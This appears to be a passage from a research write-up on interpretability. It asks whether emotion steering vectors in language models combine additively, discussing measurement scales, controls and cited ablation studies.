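Suppose readers rate a text's sadness at 1 without steering, 2 with the anger vector and 4 with the sadness vector. If the effects add, the rating with both vectors should be 5. If readers instead give 3.5, the interaction is −1.5, and the two vectors partly block each other. Researchers should measure every emotion, because the anger vector might add to sadness as expected while the sadness vector suppresses anger.

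Whether the effects of two vectors add up depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose a model answers "sad" 5% of the time, and either vector alone raises this to 27%. Adding the percentage increases predicts 49% for both vectors together. But if each vector adds the same amount to the log odds, the two together give about 72%. Effects that simply add in log odds can therefore seem to reinforce each other in percentages. Log odds are the more natural scale for a model's answers, because the model computes logits before it turns them into probabilities.

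Adding the anger vector alone at double strength is a useful control. If doubling the strength has less than twice the effect, the response is levelling off, and a negative interaction between anger and sadness may have the same cause. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model. Fitting a formula to some pairs of emotions and using it to predict others would show whether the results are predictable.

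A version of the test without judges takes less work. The researcher adds the emotion vectors at one layer, records the activations at a later one, and checks whether adding two vectors together causes a change equal to the sum of the changes each causes alone. If it does, the layers in between combine the emotions linearly. If not, the researcher can find the layer where the difference first appears.

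The experiments described here come close to this test but don't settle whether the effects of combined emotions add. Presa and Oliveira compared joy's two ingredients alone and together, but the judgements they used can't distinguish addition from interaction. Wang and colleagues compared a mixture with its strongest emotion alone, at the same vector length. This comparison shows that the other emotions matter, but not whether their effects add.

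Shu and colleagues ranked features of the same emotion by their individual effects, then ablated the top one, two, three and so on, up to thirty, together until the combined effect levelled off. On average, about three features per layer were enough for each emotion. The levelling off could mean that the features overlap, or only that the lower-ranked ones have little effect of their own. Comparing each combined effect with the sum of the individual effects would show which explanation is right.
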